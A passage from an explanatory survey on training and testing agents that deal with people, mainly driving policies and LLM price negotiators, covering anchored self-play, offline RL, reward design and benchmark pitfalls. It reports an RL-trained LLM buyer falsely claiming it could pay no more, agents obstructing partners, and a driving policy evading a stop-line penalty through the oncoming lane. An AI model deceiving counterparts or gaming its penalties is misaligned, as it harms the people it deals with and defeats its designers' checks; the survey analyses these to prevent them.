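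They first trained an *anchor*, a network that imitates a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, while minimising

self-play loss + λ × average of Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to action a in the current situation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the anchor. The sum, called the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two agree. Suppose the anchor waits 70% of the time and goes 30%. A pushy policy that goes 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.03, and a timid one that goes 1% of the time has 0.78, while one that goes half the time has only 0.08. The penalty therefore discourages both errors, provided the recorded drivers made neither.

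The table compares three policies in traffic scenes they had not trained on. In one test, the other road users replayed recorded human movements. In the other, the same policy controlled every road user.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions with replayed people | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |

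The anchored policy also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 time steps compared with 38 for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues observed it keeping larger gaps and yielding at intersections. Of its at-fault collisions, 2% had an impact above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

The replayed people couldn't react, so the test doesn't show that real drivers would find the policy easy to deal with. In the 200 hardest scenes, the policy's at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small anchor with a large model of human traffic, which can give a richer picture of how people drive. But a more accurate anchor also copies drivers' bad habits more closely. If local drivers rarely stop for pedestrians, the anchor pulls the policy towards not stopping. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that tying a policy to recorded behaviour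 keeps it from freely exploring other behaviour.

### Learning influence from recordings

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, so an untrained agent doesn't experiment on people. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train an agent for a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. In one task, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, but none of the 25 recordings showed a player deliberately getting the other to deliver a soup.

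The method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. This estimate depends on the value of the situation the action leads to. Some recordings showed a player leaving a plate on a counter, and others showed someone picking up a plate that happened to be nearby. The reward for delivering a soup therefore raises the estimated value of putting a plate near the partner. The agent learned to do this and then fetch more ingredients while the partner delivered the soup.

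An agent that can't experiment may wildly overestimate actions it has never seen. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues used *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

α × (ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action))

The sum covers every available action. The penalty shrinks as the recorded action's value rises relative to the others, so an unrecorded action gets a high value only if the rest of the data strongly supports it.

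Ten people then played with the trained agents. The offline agent scored higher than the agents trained by imitation and fictitious co-play, both on the ordinary game and on the new tasks.

A second version estimated the partner's current strategy, z, from their recent moves and chose actions using a policy π(a | s, z). When tomato soup was worth double, the agent blocked a partner who was heading for the onions and returned to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. The rise in scores between the first and last 100 steps of a game is weak evidence of influence, because no soup is ready at the start. A better test used a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the methods scored about the same with it, so the agent probably did better with people because it changed what they did.

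### Training negotiators

For a language model that bargains over a price, the reward can come straight from the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bargained over 802 products with a seller that ran on the same model but didn't learn. The buyer's reward was 1 for paying the seller's cost, 0 for spending the whole budget or failing to agree, and −1 for offering more than the budget.

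The buyer moved from timid to pushy and partly back. Before training, its opening offers were close to its budget. Within 12 rounds they were very low, and over the next eight, sellers walked away so often that its deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and its deal rate recovered. From round 30 it lowered them again, but this time it kept reaching deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

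On new products, the trained buyer closed 92% of possible deals and kept 84% of the available gain in them. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning closed as many but kept only 44%. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals and kept 41% of the gain in them, while GPT-5.4 as buyer closed 91% and kept 18%. Counting failed talks as zero, the trained buyer still kept more of the gain on average, about 31% against 17%, but nearly three times as many of its negotiations failed. Its reward counts only the buyer's gain, so holding out for a lower price can raise the expected reward even when it risks losing a deal that would have helped both sides.

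Bergemann and colleagues trained their negotiating models in two stages. Imitating synthetic negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but lowered the models' share somewhat. The researchers attribute this drop to a reward that was the same for walking away from a bad deal as for accepting one.

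Conceding quickly isn't a reliable way to get more deals either. In 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the model with the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate opened aggressively and then conceded step by step. The most accommodating buyer had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

### Writing a norm into the reward

None of these rewards distinguishes taking one's own turn from taking someone else's. The following reward for the unmarked crossing is a proposal that does, with penalties in seconds as in the original example:

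reward = −A × car's delay − fright and hard braking − 1,000 × collision − 5 × turn taken wrongly − 3 × needless stop

The last three items are 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The car takes a turn wrongly if the pedestrian has priority and it goes first. It stops needlessly if it has priority and stops for someone who then stays on the kerb. With A at 1, the expected penalties are:

| Car's action | Original example | Pedestrian has priority | Car has priority |
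|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Creep | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Go | 20 | 24.9 | 20 |

The car now stops when the pedestrian has priority and creeps when the car does. When unsure, it creeps unless it is at least 64% confident that she has priority. Raising the penalty for a wrongly taken turn from 5 to 10 lowers that threshold to 37%.

The penalty for needless stops punishes the car for not knowing what the pedestrian would do. A fairer version would apply only after she has stepped back or waved the car on. The penalty's exact definition also matters, because a policy can learn to avoid a penalty without behaving as intended. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, and their policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

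A is an assertiveness setting that the policy receives along with its observations. Suppose the 12-second penalty for creeping in front of someone who steps out covers only fright and braking. Without the two priority terms, the car creeps when A is above about 0.55 and stops when it is lower. With them, the car creeps even when the pedestrian has priority if A is above 1.45, so the setting needs a cap. Designers must also measure the effect of each value. In the policy of Sisask and colleagues, raising the penalty for leaving the road had an effect only over the first quarter of its range.

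A penalty can't replace a hard limit on risk, such as a ban on any speed from which the car couldn't stop short of the pedestrian's path. With the response model's mistaken estimate of 0.3% from the original example, the policy would still choose to go whenever the car had priority. The policy should train with the limit in place, because the scale-model cars described earlier had near misses when their planner didn't account for its shield.

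A reward for a single encounter also doesn't account for exploitation. Stopping for a pedestrian who pushes in delays the car by 4 seconds, less than the 8 it loses when both wait, so the car has no reason to resist. It loses more time only when pedestrians learn that it always stops and push in more often. The scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues used last nine seconds, too short for pedestrians to learn this. Training against exploitation would need simulated pedestrians who remember earlier encounters and push in more often if it worked before. It would also need ordinary and inattentive pedestrians, or the policy might treat everyone who steps out as trying to exploit it.

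| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness setting | Tried in simulation, as adjustable reward weights, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues and by Sisask and colleagues |
| Hard limit on risk | Tried with planners in simulation and on scale-model cars; a proposal for the self-play policies described here |
| Penalty for taking a turn wrongly | Tried for red lights; Sisask and colleagues propose one for driving past waiting pedestrians |
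| Separate penalty for needless stops | A proposal; the rewards for movement described here treat all waiting alike |
| Partners who exploit timidity | A proposal for traffic; DeepMind trained "exploiter" opponents for its StarCraft agent in 2019 |

### Partners who yield too readily

A policy may learn to push because its training partners always make room. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but every driver in that test was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first. Sisask and colleagues report that their own policies, among other faults, rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

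Their training data also suggest that one careful driver can do little alone to prevent a collision. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's weight made little difference. Adding more stubborn and inattentive partners to training would help, but too many could produce a policy that freezes.

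Negotiating agents face the same problem. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained closed fewer deals with a stronger seller model, perhaps partly because it had practised against only one seller.

### Learning to manipulate

An agent whose reward depends on its partner's actions can gain from anything that changes those actions, including obstruction and deceit. The *Overcooked* agent got its way by blocking its partner's path. The trained buyer had a budget of $56 but told a seller, "$30? I can go no higher." When the seller begged for a higher price, the buyer kept 70% of the available gain, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. The seller was only pretending to be desperate, but a buyer trained this way could treat someone who really was desperate just as harshly.

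Giving weight to the partner's reward, as in social value orientation, would discourage some pushy behaviour, but the designer has to know what the partner wants. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective can steer people towards worse choices while its own measure of success improves.

Some deceit is easier to penalise. A training program has access to the buyer's budget, so it could subtract points whenever the buyer states a false limit. This proposed penalty would still let the buyer open low, refuse offers and keep its budget private. It would be harder to apply to a phrase such as "my best offer", which may mean the most the buyer can pay or only the most it wants to pay.

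## Testing with counterparts that react

Training partners that give way too readily can make an agent pushy, and test partners that do the same can mislead its designers. The easiest test partner to use is a recording, which can't give way at all.

### What a recording can't show

To test a planner by *replay*, an engineer puts it in control of one car in a recorded scene while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose the planner merges at 12 metres per second, 15 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 15 metres per second. A driver who takes a second to notice and then brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, slows to the car's speed with 7.5 metres still between them. But the recorded driver had nobody in front of her, so in replay she keeps her speed and hits the car after 5 seconds, even though the merge was an ordinary one.

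Replay can also make a pushy car look better than it is, depending on how the recorded drivers behaved. At the unmarked crossing, a car actually loses 6 seconds on average by stopping and 4 by creeping. If every recorded driver had stopped, half the recorded pedestrians would step out whatever the tested car did, and the car would appear to lose 7 seconds by creeping, more than by stopping. If every recorded driver had kept going, only 2% of the pedestrians would step out, and the car would appear to lose just 2.2 seconds by creeping.

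Recorded negotiations have the same defect. If an agent bluffs that $30 is its final offer, the recorded seller's next line is still a reply to what the original buyer said. The seller can't call the bluff, ask a follow-up question or leave in annoyance.

Trautman and Patel conclude that testing a crowd planner on recordings can show that it probably won't work, but not that it will. Even a failure should be interpreted carefully, because a planner that reasonably expects people to make room may also fail when tested on recorded people, who can't react to it.

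### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. It can run the same scene with replayed vehicles or with vehicles that follow a rule called the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), which sets each vehicle's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

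Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ controls how acceleration tapers off as v approaches v₀. An IDM driver slows when the gap shrinks, which prevents many false collisions. But the formula has no term for neighbouring lanes, so the driver does not react to a car edging into the lane until it is directly in front.

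In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM with SMART, a model trained on recordings to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move next. They tested 14 planners. The table gives some of the scores out of 100. The replay scores come from earlier papers.

| What controlled the tested car | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
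| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed, which follows rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| Diffusion Planner, which imitates people | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL, which learned by trial and error | 94 | 93 | 90 |

The first row shows the replay problem in reverse, because the human driver's path suited the original traffic but can't adjust when simulated vehicles do something new. Diffusion Planner also loses points once the traffic reacts. *CaRL* (2025) reports the same difficulty for other planners that learned by imitation in replayed traffic.

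Nearly every planner scored lower with SMART than with IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this partly to IDM drivers leaving large gaps and yielding early, which planners can exploit. In dense traffic where the car had to change lanes, CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29. PDM-Closed's score fell less, from 62 to 46, but rule-based planners sometimes limited their drop by not changing lanes at all. There were only ten such scenes, so a few failures could account for much of either drop.

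Learned traffic doesn't always lower scores. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a different learned model on nuPlan's hardest scenes, and Diffusion Planner's score rose from 69 with IDM traffic to 76. Hagedorn and colleagues saw it fall from 68 to 63 on the same scenes. One likely reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues let only the vehicles most relevant to the tested car react and replayed the rest. The recorded human path scored 86 in their traffic but 64 in SMART traffic, which suggests that their traffic stayed closer to the recordings and so favoured planners that imitate recorded driving.

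PDM-Closed's score moved the other way. *MISTY* (2026) reports that it scored 65 on these scenes with replayed traffic and 75 with IDM traffic, but it scored only 67 in the learned traffic of Peng and colleagues. A planner's score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how the other cars were controlled.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) varied the other drivers more widely. They ran the same planners in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, repeating each scene with eight kinds of traffic. As in GIGAFLOW, one network with adjustable reward weights controlled the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The table shows six of the eight kinds of traffic.

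| Planner | Replayed | IDM | SMART | Self-play | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 21 | 24 | 30 | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| Self-play planner | 37 | 45 | 47 | 59 | 46 | 40 |
| The two combined | 52 | 57 | 63 | 74 | 53 | 39 |

Four of the five planners tested did worst among cautious drivers. Yielding vehicles block the road, and the planner PDM-Closed can't change lanes or negotiate its way past them. A test that used only aggressive drivers would have missed these stand-offs.

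The self-play planner performed best when the other drivers had been trained the same way. It almost never caused collisions with them, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in IDM traffic, and longer training didn't reliably reduce that rate.

Neither nuPlan nor this newer benchmark has pedestrians who react to the planner. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose to replay pedestrians' recorded movements because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A planner can therefore rank first on both benchmarks without anyone knowing how it would treat a hesitant pedestrian.

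### Checking the simulated people

A simulated driver is useful only if it reacts roughly as a person would. The simplest check compares its path with the real driver's recorded path. Over eight seconds, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from where the real ones had been, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. But if the tested car does something it didn't do in the recording, a realistic simulated driver should depart from the recording too.

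Researchers therefore also compare overall patterns. Peng and colleagues compared the simulated and recorded distributions of *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. On a scale where zero means identical, their traffic scored 0.015 and IDM scored 0.062. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) adds accelerations and relative speeds, measured over 1,715 vehicles. Simulated traffic could still pass these checks if the overall amount of braking was realistic but the wrong drivers were braking.

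Another option is to have people judge the simulated reactions. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports a study in which judges compared pairs of reactions to the same manoeuvre without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons. This shows that the reactions looked plausible, but real drivers might react differently.

Researchers can test agents that talk with real people instead of simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The customer is the counterpart because the agent works for the company and has to follow its policies. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and pushed back less. When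 the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more like theirs, but it resembled them less overall.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. Simulated customers could also make tasks look too hard. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. Its success rate was also higher with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%). Tests in which the simulated customer has only one way of speaking would miss that difference.

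### Measuring both kinds of error

A tester needs some measures that get worse when an agent is timid and others that get worse when it is pushy.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing rate | Share of runs in which the agent stops or takes a long detour although a person got through | Many short delays |
| Time lost | Extra time compared with a competent person in the same scene | Delays the agent causes to others |
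| Time gap | Time between one party leaving the contested space and the other reaching it | Anyone who gave up and never crossed |
| Forced hard braking | How often others must brake harder than, say, 3 m/s² because of the agent | Pedestrians who jump back |
| Deal rate | Deals as a share of talks in which a deal was possible | Poor terms |
| Value gained | Average gain over all talks, including failed ones | Unfairness to the counterpart |
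| Counterpart's rating | A score the counterpart gives afterwards | Concessions the agent shouldn't have made |

Value gained includes failed talks because an average over completed deals alone flatters firm agents.

Trautman and Patel show how to set thresholds from human behaviour. When a robot took over a recorded pedestrian's journey, they counted its path as a detour if it was more than 1.25 times as long as the pedestrian's. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 21 centimetres of anyone, the closest that two people in the recording had passed each other. A learned planner trained in a dense simulated corridor took detours in 71% of runs. The same planner trained in a sparse corridor was unsafe in 21% of runs, a problem that a test counting only detours would have missed.

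Ratings should come from real counterparts where possible. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations more favourably than the people who took part in them did. The people also judged 71% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures to be successful. In some of these, the agent may have found a reasonable solution that the check didn't recognise. In others, the customer may have been pleased with a refund that the company's policy didn't allow.

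### Why one average hides the trade-off

In nuPlan, a serious failure such as an at-fault crash reduces a scene's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is mostly a weighted average, with a weight of 5 for keeping a safe time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying speed limits and 2 for comfort. If one car always keeps a safe time to collision but makes only 60% of the possible progress, and another makes full progress but keeps a safe time to collision in only 60% of scenes, both average 87.5 out of 100 when they do everything else perfectly. The comfort term covers only the car's own passengers, so the score doesn't directly count the braking that the car forces on others.

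Real planners with similar overall scores can drive differently. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two in simulated highway roadworks, and their overall scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One got further by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Peng and colleagues also count the share of scenes a planner passes, meaning that every core measure is above half its maximum. On the hard scenes, PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component to PDM-Closed, averaged only 6 points less than PlanTF, which imitates people. But PDM-Hybrid passed 47% of the scenes, while PlanTF passed 67%.

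A curve of progress against imposed risk shows the two errors separately. The tester runs each agent at several levels of assertiveness and plots time lost against, for example, hard braking forced on others. In an invented example, agent A loses 6 seconds per crossing at its most cautious setting and forces one hard brake per 1,000 encounters. At its boldest, it loses 3 seconds and forces 20. At the same two braking rates, agent B loses 5 seconds and 2 seconds. Comparing only A's boldest setting with B's most cautious one would show that A is faster and B forces less hard braking. The full curves show that B is faster at either level of risk.

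Changing the setting moves an agent along its curve, while better predictions can improve the whole curve. Each type of counterpart needs its own curve, because an average over all pedestrians would hide harm to the few who can't see the car.

### Same scene, different counterpart

A tester can find out whether an agent responds to its counterpart by changing only the counterpart's type in a scene. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tests planners this way, with normal and hostile traffic. Scenes that a planner fails to finish count as zero in its average score, so it can't improve that score by failing early.

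Comparing scores shows whether an agent copes with each type. The proposal below also checks whether its behaviour changes when it should. At the unmarked crossing, every simulated pedestrian leans forward, then back, in exactly the same way. If the car creeps, a deferring pedestrian steps back, a determined one steps out, and one who hasn't noticed the car walks on without looking up. The tester runs each version many times and calculates

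responsiveness = P(car goes first | deferring) − P(car goes first | determined)

The score is the share of deferring pedestrians the car goes ahead of, minus the share of determined ones. A car that goes first with 90% of deferring pedestrians and 10% of determined ones scores 0.8. A car that always stops until the pedestrian has crossed scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that never gives way scores 1 − 1 = 0, because neither adjusts to the pedestrian. The tester also has to check that the car stops for everyone who hasn't noticed it.

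The car should treat all the pedestrians alike until their reactions differ. If it doesn't, the simulator is probably leaking information about their types. Changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat should never change how the car behaves, but a white cane should make it stop without waiting for a reaction.

The same design works for a price negotiation. Suppose an agent is selling a chair that is worth $50 to its principal, and asks $100. Two simulated buyers both offer $70 and say they can't go higher. One is bluffing and would pay $100. The other can pay $75 at most, and will offer that once before leaving.

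| Seller's approach | Gain from bluffing buyer | Gain from buyer near her limit | Deal rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first offer | $20 | $20 | 100% | $20 |
| Insists on $100 | $50 | $0 | 50% | $25 |
| Adjusts to each buyer's reaction | $50 | $25 | 100% | $37.50 |

The deal rate can't distinguish the soft seller from the responsive one, and the average gain makes the seller who insists on $100 look better than the one who accepts the first offer. Only the results for each buyer show that neither of these last two adjusts to the buyer. A third buyer could walk out if the agent calls her a liar, which would test how the agent treats buyers as well as what price it asks. A company that forbids its agents to exploit desperation could add a buyer who mentions that she needs the chair tonight, and check that the price doesn't rise.

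Single encounters can't reveal exploitation, so some counterparts need a memory. Suppose a simulated pedestrian pushes in 20% of the time, and each success moves that chance a tenth of the remaining way to 100%. After ten successes, she pushes in 72% of the time. The tester tracks how this rate and the car's delay change over many simulated days, then repeats the test with pedestrians who forget. The difference between the two tests is the effect of exploitation. The tester needs real data, such as observations from the European minibus trials, to estimate how much each success raises the chance.

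A returning buyer can exploit a seller's habits in the same way. If the seller asks $100 and always splits the difference, a buyer who opens at $70 pays $85. Next time she can open at $20 and pay $60.

### Tests with real people

Researchers can study how strangers react to a driverless car by hiding the driver. In *I, AV*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) filmed 520 pedestrians as a driver dressed as a car seat drove a Nissan Leaf around a university campus over five days. The car carried one of three displays, which Road Safety GB's *'Ghost driver' study uses visual displays to communicate with pedestrians* describes as a light strip that imitated an eye's pupil, a vehicle icon with words such as "giving way", and an expressive face with human-like language. The researchers timed how long people took to cross and counted their glances and gestures.

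People looked more at the face and took longer to cross when the car displayed it. Some gestured to the car even though they could see no driver. Large, Li and Burnett add that many pedestrians reported still relying on the car's movements, so testing displays alone would miss much of what they respond to.

This study compared displays, but the same disguise could test assertiveness. The driver would toss a coin before each encounter to decide whether to stop or creep. The results could be used to estimate how each action changes the chance that a pedestrian steps out. Ordinary recordings can't show this reliably because drivers choose when to creep. If the true chances were 50% and 20%, about 40 encounters with each action would usually be enough to detect the difference. The driver could creep only where this was acceptable anyway, since the pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

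Virtual reality allows riskier tests, but people may behave differently when they know they are safe, as they may have in the virtual crossing experiments by Camara, Dickinson and Fox. In field trials, people's real time and safety are at stake, but the tester's presence can change their behaviour, as it may have in the dining hall experiment. Participants in negotiation tests can bargain with their own money, unlike those in the customer service study, who were acting out a role and lost no money when a refund was refused.

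Testing every version of an agent with people takes too long. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people. If the agents rank differently with real people, the simulated people were misleading.

Crash statistics come from real streets but are a poor measure of assertiveness, partly because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a cautious fleet has one serious crash every 10 million miles, and a more assertive style would raise that rate by 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a company would have to drive about 760 million miles in each style. If it instead counted how often its cars forced others to brake hard, which might happen once every 100 miles, it could detect a 50% increase in about 7,600 miles in each style.

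Crash counts can also hide overly cautious driving. If a car stops for no good reason and another driver hits it from behind, the crash may be recorded as the other driver's fault. Counts of hard braking are a better guide only if they predict crashes. Neither count includes pedestrians who gave up their turn to cross, so someone has to watch video of the kerb to count them.
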